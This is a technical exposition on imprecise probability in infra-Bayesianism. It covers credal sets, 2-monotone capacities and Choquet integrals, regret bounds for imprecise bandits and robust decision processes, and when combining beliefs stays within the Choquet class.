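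The total-variation ball of radius ε contains every distribution that differs from P₀ by at most ε on every event. Requiring P(A) ≥ P₀(A) − ε for all A is enough, because applying this to complements gives the upper bounds. So the ball is the core of the capacity with φ(t) = max(0, t − ε). The worst case for f moves probability ε from the outcomes where f is largest to an outcome where f is smallest. In the example with four outcomes and ε = 1/4, this moves all the probability of the value 3 to the value 0, so the lower expectation is (0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75.

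The pari-mutuel model takes its name from a form of racetrack betting in which the operator keeps a share ε of all stakes and the winners divide the rest. If a fraction P₀(x) of the money is on horse x, a ticket that pays $1 when x wins costs P₀(x)/(1 − ε). The model uses these prices as upper bounds on probabilities:

P(x) ≤ P₀(x)/(1 − ε) for every x.

This is the core of the capacity with φ(t) = max(0, (t − ε)/(1 − ε)). To minimise the expected value of f, one starts with the worst outcome and assigns each outcome as much probability as the bounds allow until the total reaches 1. The result is the average of f over the worst 1 − ε fraction of P₀, called conditional value at risk in finance. In the example, it is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.

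The function φ for the total-variation ball is (1 − ε) times that of the pari-mutuel model. The ball's lower expectation is therefore ε times the minimum of f plus (1 − ε) times the conditional value at risk, which here is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. A total-variation ball is thus a pari-mutuel model with contamination added. Robust statistics uses both contamination sets and total-variation balls as neighbourhoods of P₀.

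Neither the total-variation ball nor the pari-mutuel model always gives a belief function. With P₀ uniform on three outcomes and ε = 1/3, the pari-mutuel bounds cap each outcome's probability at 1/2. These bounds give the capacity τ, whose Möbius weight on X is −1/2. Total-variation balls around the uniform distribution on three outcomes do give belief functions, but the ball around the uniform distribution on four outcomes with ε = 1/4 does not. Its lower probabilities are 0 for single outcomes, 1/4 for pairs and 1/2 for triples, so each triple has Möbius weight 1/2 − 3 × 1/4 = −1/4.

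Some convex distortions give belief functions. If φ(t) = t², then ν(A) is the probability that two independent draws from P₀ both fall in A. The corresponding random set consists of the two outcomes drawn, and the Choquet integral of f is the expected value of the smaller of two independent values of f. The distortion φ(t) = t^1.5 is also convex, but it does not give a belief function when P₀ is uniform on three outcomes, because the weight on X is negative, about −0.056.

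Probability intervals set a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) for each outcome. The credal set is not empty if the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. By the earlier formula for such bounds, ν(A) = max(Σl inside A, 1 − Σu outside A). De Campos and colleagues proved that this capacity is 2-monotone, and the argument about convex functions gives a short proof. Let L(A) be the sum of l(x) over A, let W(A) be the sum of u(x) − l(x) over A, and let c be the sum of all the upper bounds minus 1. Then the formula becomes

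ν(A) = L(A) + max(0, W(A) − c).

L is additive, so it adds the same amount to both sides of the 2-monotone inequality. The other term is a convex function of the additive function W.

The worst case gives each outcome its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose f is 0, 1 and 2 on three outcomes with probability intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.4, 0.6]. The lower bounds leave 0.3 to distribute. The first outcome gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound, and the second gets the other 0.1. The worst case is therefore (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the lower expectation is 1.1.

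### Credal sets smaller than their core

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/P₀(x)) measures how far P is from P₀. The Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r contains every P with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ r. Its worst cases come from exponential weights. For θ > 0, let P_θ(x) be proportional to P₀(x)e^(−θf(x)). Since KL(P‖P_θ) is never negative, expanding it gives

E_P(f) ≥ −[KL(P‖P₀) + ln E_P₀(e^(−θf))]/θ,

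with equality when P = P_θ. Replacing KL(P‖P₀) with r gives a lower bound for the whole ball. The best bound over all θ > 0 is the lower expectation, and if the ball doesn't reach the minimum of f, the worst case is the P_θ whose divergence from P₀ is exactly r.

The weights depend on the values of f as well as on their order. If P₀ is uniform on {a, b, c}, f = (0, 1, 2) and r ≈ 0.143, the worst case is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), with weights that halve at each step, and the lower expectation is 4/7 ≈ 0.571. The lower probabilities of {b, c} and {c} are about 0.405 and 0.105, so the Choquet integral is 0.51. It is smaller than the lower expectation because no single distribution in the ball minimises the probabilities of both {b, c} and {c}.

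The lower probability of a divergence ball around P₀ is still 2-monotone. The distribution that lowers P(A) to a given value with the least divergence from P₀ keeps the proportions inside A and inside its complement as they are in P₀, so the lower probability of A depends only on P₀(A). It is a convex function of P₀(A) because the divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, and this convexity implies 2-monotonicity. With three or more outcomes, unless the ball contains every distribution, the Choquet integral does not always equal the minimum expectation over the ball. This is because the ball has a curved boundary and is smaller than the core of its lower probability, which is a polytope.

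A constraint on a mean can lose even more. Let K contain every distribution with E_P(g) ≥ c, where c lies strictly between the minimum of g and its maximum M. An outcome x with g(x) < c can have probability at most

π(x) = (M − c)/(M − g(x)),

because the rest of the probability must pull the mean back up to c and can do no better than the value M. This is Markov's inequality applied to M − g. An event whose outcomes all have g below c has the largest of these bounds as its upper probability, and any other event has upper probability 1. The lower probability is therefore a necessity measure, the simplest kind of belief function here. But whenever g takes more than two values, K is smaller than the core. On three outcomes with different values of g, the line E_P(g) = c is not parallel to any side of the triangle, as a bound on an event's probability would be. An exact mean constraint has the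 same problem, and the fair game with P(a) = P(c) is an example.

In a last group, the lower probability itself is not 2-monotone. The two fair coins with an unknown relationship belong here.

| Model | Credal set | Lower probability of A ≠ X | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ for any Q | (1 − ε)P₀(A) | Belief function |
| Block probabilities | P(Bᵢ) = pᵢ | Sum of pᵢ over blocks inside A | Belief function |
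| P-box | Cumulative function between F̲ and F̄ | Probability that the random interval lies inside A | Belief function |
| Necessity measure | P(A) ≥ N(A) | 1 − max of π outside A | Belief function |
| Total-variation ball | P within ε of P₀ on every event | max(0, P₀(A) − ε) | 2-monotone |
| Pari-mutuel | P(x) ≤ P₀(x)/(1 − ε) | max(0, (P₀(A) − ε)/(1 − ε)) | 2-monotone |
| Probability intervals | l(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ u(x) | max(Σl inside A, 1 − Σu outside A) | 2-monotone |
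| Kullback–Leibler ball | KL(P‖P₀) ≤ r | A convex function of P₀(A) | Smaller than its core |
| Mean constraint | E_P(g) ≥ c | 1 − max of π outside A | Smaller than its core |
| Two fair coins | P(A₁) = P(A₂) = 1/2 | Depends on how A meets A₁ and A₂ | Not 2-monotone |

### Affine credal sets

An affine credal set contains all the distributions that satisfy given linear equations. Kosoy has said that it is not yet clear which kinds of infradistribution the theory needs, but that the results on learning suggest affine ones, which are a narrower class than crisp ones.

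Fixing the probabilities of the blocks of a partition gives an affine credal set that is also the core of a belief function. On a finite set, these are the only affine credal sets whose lower expectations are Choquet integrals.

To prove this, suppose that K is affine and is the core of a 2-monotone capacity. Each corner of K comes from adding the outcomes in some order. Swapping two neighbours x and y in that order can only move probability between x and y. Two outcomes belong to the same block if a chain of nonzero moves connects them. Repeated swaps lead from any corner to any other and never move probability between blocks, so all distributions in K agree on the probability of each block. Conversely, the corners before and after each move satisfy K's linear equations, so the equations still hold if we move any other amount of probability between x and y. Therefore K contains every distribution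 with these block probabilities.

Neither class contains the other. A contamination set with 0 < ε < 1 is the core of a belief function but isn't affine, because defining it requires inequalities other than P(x) ≥ 0. The credal set for the fair game is affine but isn't the core of any capacity. A single distribution belongs to both classes, with each outcome as its own block, and so does complete ignorance, with X as the only block. Sharp infradistributions also belong to both, since they fix the probability of one event at 1.

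### Bandits with affine hypotheses

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, called an arm, and learns from the outcomes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a version in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each arm. When the agent chooses an arm, nature can pick any distribution from that arm's set, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. The agent knows the class of possible hypotheses but not which one is true.

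The regret after N rounds compares the agent's reward with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis:

regret = N · (largest lower expectation of the reward over all arms) − (expected total reward against the worst nature).

In Kosoy's motivating example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The hypothesis fixes the expected number of leisure trips residents take but leaves open the split between the beach and the cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights.

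The linear setting describes a hypothesis by a vector θ. With finitely many outcomes, the credal set for arm x contains every distribution P with

F(x, θ, P) = 0,

where F is linear in θ and in P. The credal sets are therefore affine. In one of Kosoy's examples there are three outcomes, and each credal set is a segment through the centre of the triangle of distributions. Both the arm and the hypothesis are angles, and their sum gives the direction of the segment. If only the third outcome earns a reward of 1, the best arm makes the segment parallel to the opposite side, which fixes the probability of that outcome at 1/3. This credal set is the core of a belief function. The segment is parallel to a side in only three directions, so almost every other arm has a credal set that is not a core.

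Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that are still plausible. It works in cycles:

1. Find the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest guaranteed reward, and choose that hypothesis's best arm.
2. Repeat this arm and average the outcomes until the average is precise enough to narrow the confidence set substantially.
3. Discard every hypothesis whose equations fit the average outcome too poorly, and start a new cycle.

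If the arm yields the reward that the optimistic hypothesis guarantees, the agent loses nothing, because that reward is at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. If the arm yields less, the outcomes violate the optimistic hypothesis's equations and the algorithm learns from them. The confidence set can shrink substantially only a limited number of times before the remaining hypotheses nearly agree.

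The general regret bound, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C.

D_Z is the dimension of the space that contains θ, D_W is the number of independent equations, and C is the range of the reward. R is the largest norm of a hypothesis. Roughly, R is large when an error in θ that has little effect at one arm can have a large effect at another. S is the sine of the smallest angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of distributions. If this angle is small, a point can satisfy the equations and lie close to the set of distributions but still be far from every distribution in the credal set. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound and may be infinite.

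A better bound holds if there is a gap g > 0. This means that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends a bad arm, its credal set for that arm is at least a distance g from the true one. The regret then grows only logarithmically:

R² · S⁻² · D_Z⁴ · D_W^(5/3) · (ln N)/g + D_Z² · C.

Kosoy also proves that the parameters R and S are necessary. For instance, in a two-dimensional family with R of order N^(3/2), every algorithm has regret proportional to N.

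If the hypotheses fix the probabilities of k events that can occur in any combination, S is at least 1/k. For one event, S = 1 and each credal set fixes the probabilities of two blocks, the event and its complement. For two events, each with probability strictly between 0 and 1, S is at least 1/2 even though the lower probability is never 2-monotone, as with the two coins. Fixing a single conditional probability also gives S = 1, as in the fair game, where a win has probability 1/2 given that the game is not a draw. So how hard a class is to learn, as measured by S, has little to do with whether its credal sets are cores.

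Kosoy also considers outcomes that are sequences of n steps, where the hypothesis fixes the distribution of some steps given the earlier ones and leaves the others free. Here S = 1 and R ≤ 4n. In a medical example, a doctor adjusts a patient's dose every month. The model gives the probability of symptom A and the probability of symptom C given A and B, but leaves symptom B unconstrained. If the model described only symptom A, each credal set would be the core of a belief function. Adding the conditional probabilities of C takes the model outside the Choquet class, but it remains affine.

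### Inequalities are harder to learn

Contamination sets, interval models and total-variation balls all need inequalities, so the linear theory doesn't cover them. Kosoy shows why the theory is restricted to equations, using a family of half-spaces (the regions on one side of a plane) with arms that are unit vectors in D dimensions. Every algorithm has regret of at least order N^((D−3)/(D−1)) on this family, which is N^0.9 for D = 21. Although the family has few parameters, no exponent below 1 bounds the regret for every D. An equation is easier to test because an average outcome off its plane shows that it is wrong, while an average well inside a half-space gives little information about where the boundary lies.

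This result does not prove that interval or contamination models are hard to learn, because its outcomes form a cone with a round base instead of a simplex of distributions. But Kosoy also reports, without giving the argument, that hypotheses consisting of an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds when the agent sees only its reward. If the reward is always 0 or 1, such an inequality bounds the probability of one event, and the hypothesis is a belief function. So a simple capacity doesn't seem to be enough to make learning easy.

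### Regret bounds for arbitrary credal sets

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) drops the restriction to equations and lets models assign any closed convex set of distributions to each action. The online announcement, *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, explains that "robust" here means infra-Bayesian.

The theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much an agent can lose to models that it can't yet distinguish from its current estimate. For credal sets, "can't distinguish" has a direction, because a large set can imitate a small one but not the reverse. Appel and Kosoy therefore use the distance

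D(Ψ → Φ) = max over P in Ψ of min over Q in Φ of D(P, Q),

which is 0 exactly when Ψ ⊆ Φ. Here D(P, Q) is the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between two distributions. The agent chooses a distribution p over actions, and an opponent spreads a total weight of at most 1 over models. The new coefficient is the regret that the opponent can cause if the average squared distance from the agent's estimate to these models stays below ε². An agent with a good enough estimator then has regret of about 2T times this coefficient over T rounds, plus estimation errors.

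For a finite class of models, the estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true model, that model's bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible, so the estimates must become compatible with every true model. Another bettor always bets on low rewards, which keeps the market from overestimating rewards.

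If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good estimators exist, some algorithm has regret below a power of T with exponent less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm achieves such a bound. In the linear setting, the new theory reduces the dependence on the number of parameters from D_Z² to D_Z, which matches classical linear bandit theory.

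Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to a robust Markov decision process, in which a credal set describes the reward and next state after each action. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, they obtain a regret bound of order √(H²S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and it's an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret proportional to √T.

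This result uses half-spaces. For each step and state, a hypothesis specifies one recommended action and requires the reward plus some function of the next state to have a mean of at least c under that action, but doesn't constrain the other actions. Every decision process of this kind has a surrogate hypothesis of this form, and low regret against the surrogate guarantees low regret against the original. The surrogate only has to preserve one lower expectation per state, while a capacity would store a bound for every event. With finitely many possible rewards, these hypotheses are mean constraints, so their lower probabilities are necessity measures, but their credal sets are usually smaller than the cores of those measures. The negative result for half-spaces doesn't rule this out, because the regret bound may grow with the number of states.

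### Learning sharp beliefs

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that are Choquet integrals. In each round, the learner sees an instance x and predicts a set of labels. A hypothesis h gives the set h(x) of possible labels for x. For example, the laws of physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but don't determine what the driver will do. In infra-Bayesian terms, h(x) is a sharp infradistribution, that is, a belief function with a single focal set.

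The learner's prediction α is correct if it contains the actual label y and includes no label that the true hypothesis h* rules out:

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

With finitely many labels, the number of mistakes that the best learner must make in N rounds either stays bounded, grows as √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N, depending on the hypothesis class.

One of Kosoy's examples shows where √N comes from. The instances are the natural numbers and the labels are 0 and 1. Hypothesis h_k allows only label 1 at instance k and both labels everywhere else. Suppose instance 5 keeps appearing with label 1. If the true hypothesis is h₅, predicting {0, 1} is too wide and counts as a mistake every time. If it isn't, predicting {1} is a mistake whenever a 0 appears. A learner that switches to {1} after m appearances can make up to m mistakes by predicting too widely. An opponent can also show an instance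 m times with label 1, show a 0 just after the switch, and move on to a new instance, causing about N/m mistakes over N rounds. Choosing m ≈ √N keeps both counts to about √N.

Kosoy leaves hypotheses that predict sets of distributions to future work, so these results don't extend to general belief functions.

None of the regret and mistake bounds in these three works uses 2-monotonicity. The bounds depend on dimensions, angles, distances between distributions and combinatorial properties of sets of labels. 2-monotonicity could still help with computation, which neither regret analysis covers. The algorithms in both analyses repeatedly need the guaranteed reward of an action under a given hypothesis. This reward is a lower expectation, which the algorithm could compute by sorting if the hypothesis is 2-monotone.

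## Combining beliefs and building them in stages

Agents usually build a belief out of simpler ones by averaging several hypotheses, ignoring some details, adding a constraint, or predicting one step and then the next. Infra-Bayesianism has an operation for each of these. When the result exists, all these operations turn crisp infradistributions into crisp infradistributions, but only some turn Choquet integrals into Choquet integrals.

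In the table, all outcome sets are finite, and the beliefs h, h₁, h₂, … are Choquet integrals of 2-monotone capacities with cores K, K₁, K₂, …. "Preserved" means the result is again the Choquet integral of a capacity of the same kind. The notation f(x,·) means f as a function of y, with x fixed.

| Operation | Value of f | 2-monotone | Infinitely monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with probabilities ζᵢ | Σ ζᵢhᵢ(f) | Preserved | Preserved |
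| Pushforward along g | h(f∘g) | Preserved | Preserved |
| Pullback along g | h(y ↦ min of f over g⁻¹(y)) | Preserved | Preserved |
| Union | min(h₁(f), h₂(f)) | Not always | Not always |
| Intersection | Lower expectation over K₁∩K₂ | Not always | Not always |
| Multi-stage product, precise first stage | Σ p(x)·hₓ(f(x,·)) | Preserved | Preserved |
| Multi-stage product, sharp second stages | h(x ↦ min of f(x,·) over Γ(x)) | Preserved | Preserved |
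| Multi-stage product in general | h(x ↦ hₓ(f(x,·))) | Not always | Not always |

### Mixtures, pushforwards and pullbacks

Mixing beliefs with known probabilities ζᵢ and capacities νᵢ gives a belief with capacity Σ ζᵢνᵢ. Each νᵢ satisfies the 2-monotone inequality, so their weighted average does too. The same holds for the inequalities with more events. The Choquet integral is linear in the capacity, so expectations under the mixture are Choquet integrals with respect to the averaged capacity. For belief functions, mixing averages the masses with weights ζᵢ.

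A pushforward relabels or merges outcomes. If g maps X to Y, the pushforward of ν gives each event B in Y the value ν(g⁻¹(B)). Preimages preserve unions and intersections, so any inequality that ν satisfies for unions and intersections also holds for the pushforward. The upper level sets of f∘g are the preimages of those of f, so the Choquet integral of f under the pushforward equals the integral of f∘g under ν. A mass on A moves to the image g(A).

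Pushforwards can also simplify a belief. The capacity τ is not a belief function, but merging b and c produces a belief function with mass 1/2 on the merged outcome and 1/2 on the whole set.

A pullback goes in the opposite direction, from a belief about g(x) to a belief about x, and represents someone who knows nothing else about x. The Ellsberg urn is the pullback of the distribution (1/3, 2/3) on "red" and "not red". Suppose g is surjective, and let A_* be the set of all y with g⁻¹(y) ⊆ A. These are the values of g(x) that guarantee x ∈ A, so the pullback gives A the value ν(A_*).

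A value y guarantees A∩B exactly when it guarantees both A and B, and if it guarantees either one, it guarantees A∪B. So (A∩B)_* = A_*∩B_* and (A∪B)_* ⊇ A_*∪B_*, which gives

ν((A∪B)_*) + ν((A∩B)_*) ≥ ν(A_*∪B_*) + ν(A_*∩B_*) ≥ ν(A_*) + ν(B_*).

The same argument works for any number of events. Petturiti and Vantaggi cite the general result, in which ν(A_*) is the inner measure of A. The functional is the Choquet integral of the new capacity because the minimum of f over g⁻¹(y) is at least t exactly when y guarantees the event f ≥ t.

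### Unions

The union of two beliefs does not specify which of them is right. Its functional maps f to the smaller of h₁(f) and h₂(f), and its credal set is the convex hull of K₁ ∪ K₂.

Even the union of two ordinary probability distributions can be outside the Choquet class. The fair game with an unknown chance of a draw is the union of "a draw for certain" and "a win or a loss with probability 1/2 each". Its lower probability is a belief function, but its credal set is smaller than the core. The credal set for two fair coins with an unknown relationship is the union of a distribution in which the coins always match and one in which they always differ. Its lower probability isn't even 2-monotone.

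The union of two different distributions is a Choquet integral only if they differ on exactly two outcomes. This follows from the earlier argument about affine credal sets, since each swap of neighbours moves probability between only two outcomes. A union of sharp infradistributions is always a Choquet integral, because the union of "the outcome is in C₁" and "the outcome is in C₂" is "the outcome is in C₁∪C₂".

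### Intersections

The intersection of two beliefs contains the distributions that satisfy both. If no distribution does, the two beliefs contradict each other and the intersection does not exist.

The two fair coins also show that intersecting credal sets doesn't always preserve 2-monotonicity, even when both sets come from belief functions. Let A be the event that the first coin lands heads and B the event that the second does. Knowing only that the first coin is fair gives a belief function with mass 1/2 on A and 1/2 on its complement, and knowing only that the second is fair gives one with mass 1/2 on B and 1/2 on its complement. The intersection of their credal sets is the set of all joint distributions in which both coins are fair, and its lower probability isn't 2-monotone, as we saw earlier.

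This is an example of a free product, which in infra-Bayesianism means the set of all joint distributions whose marginals lie in two given credal sets. Destercke's *Independence concepts in evidence theory* calls this set "unknown interaction". The free product is the intersection of two pullbacks, one for each variable. Pullbacks are safe, so the intersection causes the failure here.

Unlike a union, an intersection of cores is always a core, because it contains exactly the distributions with P(A) ≥ max(ν₁(A), ν₂(A)) for every A. However, its lower probability may not be 2-monotone. On three outcomes every lower probability is 2-monotone, but the intersection's may still not be infinitely monotone. For example, the conditions P(a) ≤ 1/2 and P(b) ≤ 1/2 together give a belief function with mass 1/2 on {b, c} and 1/2 on {a, c}. The condition P(c) ≤ 1/2 gives another, with mass 1/2 on {a, b}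 and 1/2 on the whole set. The intersection of their cores is the core of τ.

An agent can return to the class of 2-monotone capacities by giving up some information. Montes, Miranda and Vicig use linear programming to find a 2-monotone capacity that is as close as possible to a given lower probability without adding information. For the two coins, A∪B has lower probability 1/2 and A∩B has 0. The new capacity can't exceed these numbers, so by 2-monotonicity its values on A and B add up to at most 1/2. The same limit applies to every other pair of results with one from each coin. One solution keeps the first coin fair and puts no constraint on the second. Another lets each coin's chance of heads range from 1/4 to 3/4. If we measure closeness by the total shortfall over all events, these two are equally close to the original lower probability, and no other 2-monotone capacity that adds no information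 is closer.

### Two safe kinds of multi-stage product

A multi-stage product combines a belief h about x with a belief hₓ about y for each possible x. Its value for a function f of both is

h(x ↦ hₓ(f(x,·))).

Murphy first picks a distribution for x. After seeing x, Murphy picks a distribution for y from the credal set for that x. We compute the value backwards. For each x, we find the worst-case expected value over the distributions for y, and then we take the worst-case expectation of these values over the distributions for x.

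Wagner and Tonn prove that this calculation gives the right lower probability for any event A about the second stage. Among all joint distributions that respect the lower probabilities ν for x and νₓ for y given x, the smallest probability of A is the minimum of Σ q(x)νₓ(A) over the distributions q in the core of ν. They also identify two cases in which the result is always as monotone as the input capacities.

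In one of these cases, x has known probabilities p(x). For an event E about both stages, let Eₓ be the set of all y with (x, y) in E. Then the lower probability of E is

λ(E) = Σ p(x)νₓ(Eₓ).

Since (E∪F)ₓ = Eₓ∪Fₓ and (E∩F)ₓ = Eₓ∩Fₓ, every inequality that holds for all the νₓ also holds for λ. The section at x of an upper level set of f is the upper level set of f(x, ·) at the same level, so the product is the Choquet integral with respect to λ. If the second stages are belief functions, a mass mₓ(B) on B becomes a mass p(x)mₓ(B) on {x}×B.

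In the other case, the first stage can be any 2-monotone capacity ν, but the second stages are sharp, meaning that after x we know only that y is in some set Γ(x). E is certain after x exactly when Γ(x) ⊆ Eₓ, so λ(E) is ν of the set of x that guarantee E. The argument for pullbacks used only the properties of guarantees, so it also applies here. Wagner and Tonn leave this step as an exercise. A focal set A of the first stage becomes the set of pairs (x, y) with x in A and y in Γ(x).

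### An unknown choice followed by a coin

Suppose x is either x₁ or x₂, and we know nothing about which. Someone then tosses a fair coin with results y₁ and y₂. Both stages are belief functions, but the first isn't precise and the second isn't sharp.

The lower probability of an event is the smaller of its probabilities after x₁ and after x₂. Let

E = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₁)} and F = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)}.

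E is the event that the coin shows y₁, and F is the event that the coin matches the choice. Both have probability 1/2 after either choice, so their lower probabilities add up to 1. Their union contains both results after x₂ but only y₁ after x₁, so its lower probability is 1/2. Their intersection contains nothing after x₂, so its lower probability is 0. The lower probabilities of the union and intersection therefore add up to 1/2, which is less than 1, so 2-monotonicity fails.

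Now let f = 1_E + 1_F. After x₁, f is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and after x₂ it is always 1. Its expected value is 1 either way, so its lower expectation is 1, but its Choquet integral is λ(E∪F) + λ(E∩F) = 1/2.

This is the two-coin example with different labels. The events E and F each have probability exactly 1/2, and we don't know how they are related.

If someone tosses the coin first and Murphy then chooses x, the first stage is precise and the product is a belief function. It has mass 1/2 on each of {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₁)} and {(x₁, y₂), (x₂, y₂)}. Murphy can now see the coin and choose the x that doesn't match, so the lower probability of F drops from 1/2 to 0. The lower expectation of f is the average of min(2, 1) and min(0, 1), which is 1/2.

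The belief that is easier to compute with is also more pessimistic. If x is chosen first, the coin is independent of x, but if the coin is flipped first, x can depend on it in any way. The credal set then contains every joint distribution in which the coin is fair.

### Exactly when a multi-stage product is safe

The two safe cases can be mixed, with each first-stage outcome falling under either one. Let the first stage be a 2-monotone capacity ν with dual ν̄, and let every second stage be the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity. The product is a Choquet integral if and only if each first-stage outcome x has either a precise probability (ν({x}) = ν̄({x})) or a sharp second stage.

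To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose that an outcome x₁ meets neither requirement. A 2-monotone capacity whose only values are 0 and 1 is sharp, so there is an event B about y whose lower probability r after x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Write v and v̄ for the lower and upper probability of x₁. Let G be the event that x₁ occurs followed by B, and let G′ be G together with everything that can happen after other first-stage outcomes. Working backwards, we get

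- h(1_G) = rv, because the second stage is worth r after x₁ and 0 otherwise.
- h(1_G′) = 1 − (1 − r)v̄, because the second stage is worth r after x₁ and 1 otherwise.
- h(1_G + 1_G′) = 1 − (1 − 2r)v̄ if r ≤ 1/2, and 1 + (2r − 1)v if r ≥ 1/2, because the second stage is worth 2r after x₁ and 1 otherwise.

Here h stands for the whole product. In both cases,

h(1_G + 1_G′) − h(1_G) − h(1_G′) = min(r, 1 − r)·(v̄ − v).

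The events are nested, so this difference would be 0 for a Choquet integral. Here it is positive because the probability of x₁ is imprecise and r is neither 0 nor 1.

Conversely, suppose that every outcome meets one of the requirements. If x has a precise probability p, adding x to any event raises ν by exactly p, because the increase always lies between ν({x}) and ν̄({x}), which both equal p. So we can split off a term p·hₓ(f(x,·)) for each such x, as in the first safe case. The remaining outcomes all have sharp second stages, so the second safe case covers them. The sum is the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone capacity.

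In the Ellsberg urn, for example, tossing a coin after drawing a red ball keeps the result in the class, because red has probability exactly 1/3. Tossing a coin after drawing a black ball takes the result out of the class, because the probability of black is only known to lie between 0 and 2/3, and comonotone additivity fails by 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Discarding x at the end doesn't reliably help. It does in the example with the unknown choice, where it leaves just a fair coin. But complete ignorance followed by a random draw can produce any credal set with finitely many corners. If x is an unknown choice of corner and y is drawn from the distribution at that corner, the resulting belief about y is the original credal set. An agent with a list of precise hypotheses but no prior over them is in this position. With a precise prior, its belief would be a mixture of the hypotheses, which avoids the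 problem.

### Why histories leave the class

Infra-Bayesianism builds beliefs about an agent's future by repeating the multi-stage product. Each step gives a credal set for the next observation, and this set may depend on everything that came before.

Take a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 on every toss, possibly a different chance each time. One toss is a belief function with mass 0.4 on heads, 0.4 on tails and 0.2 on both together. For two tosses, consider a payoff of 2 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 1 whenever the first toss is tails. After heads, the worst-case value is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. After tails, it is 1. Murphy therefore makes heads as likely as possible on the first toss, and the lower expectation is

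0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88.

We can also treat the two tosses as a single belief about four sequences, sorted by payoff. The payoff is at least 1 with lower probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, and it is 2 with lower probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The Choquet integral is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which is too low. The lower probability of the four sequences is still 2-monotone, so checking only events would not reveal the problem. As in the fair game, the credal set is smaller than its core.

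For longer histories, we can apply the condition at each step. A possible history has an imprecise probability once it includes an observation whose probability was imprecise. Every later step must then be sharp, so chance can come before ignorance on a path but not after it. A model with interval probabilities at every step, such as this coin, violates the condition at the second step.

Each step on its own is still a Choquet integral. The value 0.88 came from sorting the two results of the second toss after each first toss, then sorting the two results of the first toss. Working backwards doesn't require the capacity of the whole history, though the number of possible histories affects the amount of computation.

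### Independent beliefs

In infra-Bayesianism, a multi-stage product is called a direct product if the belief about y is the same after every x. The order of the stages can still matter, as in the earlier example of the unknown choice and the coin. Murphy has the same options for y after every x, but can pick a different one for each x.

For credal sets, the direct product is what Destercke calls epistemic irrelevance. Learning x doesn't change our uncertainty about y, but learning y may change our uncertainty about x. Strong independence also requires y to have the same distribution after every x. Random set independence, which is weaker than both, applies to two belief functions and gives each set A×B the mass m₁(A)m₂(B), so the result is always a belief function. The credal set for strong independence lies inside the one for epistemic irrelevance, which lies inside the one for random set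 independence.

Destercke illustrates these notions with two urns. The first holds four red, two white and four unpainted balls, and the second holds two red, three white and five unpainted ones. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and a painter then paints any unpainted ball red or white. The lower probability that the two balls end up the same colour depends on what the painter knows:

| What the painter knows | Calculation | Lower probability of a match |
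|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other ball (strong independence) | 0.8×0.2 + 0.2×0.8 | 0.32 |
| The second ball's final colour when painting the first | 0.2×0.4 + 0.8×0.2 | 0.24 |
| The first ball's final colour when painting the second | 0.8×0.2 + 0.2×0.3 | 0.22 |
| Both balls before painting either (random set independence) | 0.4×0.2 + 0.2×0.3 | 0.14 |

The second and third rows are the two direct products. They differ, and neither is a Choquet integral, because the colour of the first ball to be finished has an imprecise probability and the belief about the other ball's colour is not sharp. The last row comes from a belief function, under which a match is guaranteed only when both balls already had the same colour.

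Destercke (2013), in *Independence and 2-monotonicity*, finds that combining 2-monotone beliefs under the main notions of independence usually gives a joint belief that is not 2-monotone. An earlier paper, *2-monotonicity and independence*, lists strong independence, epistemic independence (irrelevance in both directions) and epistemic irrelevance among the notions that fail to preserve 2-monotonicity. The exception is random set independence, extended from belief functions to 2-monotone lower probabilities. Like the approximation for the two coins, it keeps the joint belief 2-monotone by enlarging the credal set, so it gives a safe lower bound.

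Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to define independence for agents with non-additive beliefs. *On Independence for Non-Additive Measures, with a Fubini Theorem* (1997) shows that the obvious definition, which requires ν(A×B) = ν₁(A)ν₂(B), doesn't determine a unique joint capacity. Requiring the joint capacity to be a belief function makes it unique. Fubini's theorem, which lets one integrate over two variables in either order, holds only for a special class of functions.

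*Products of non-additive measures* (2012) calls these functions slice-comonotonic and shows that one side of the theorem holds for all integrable functions with the Möbius product, which multiplies Möbius weights. For belief functions on finite sets, the Möbius product is random set independence. It averages the minimum of f over A×B, while a direct product makes Murphy choose x once for all possible focal sets B. In this case, the inequality holds because Murphy has less information in the direct product, so its value is at least as high.

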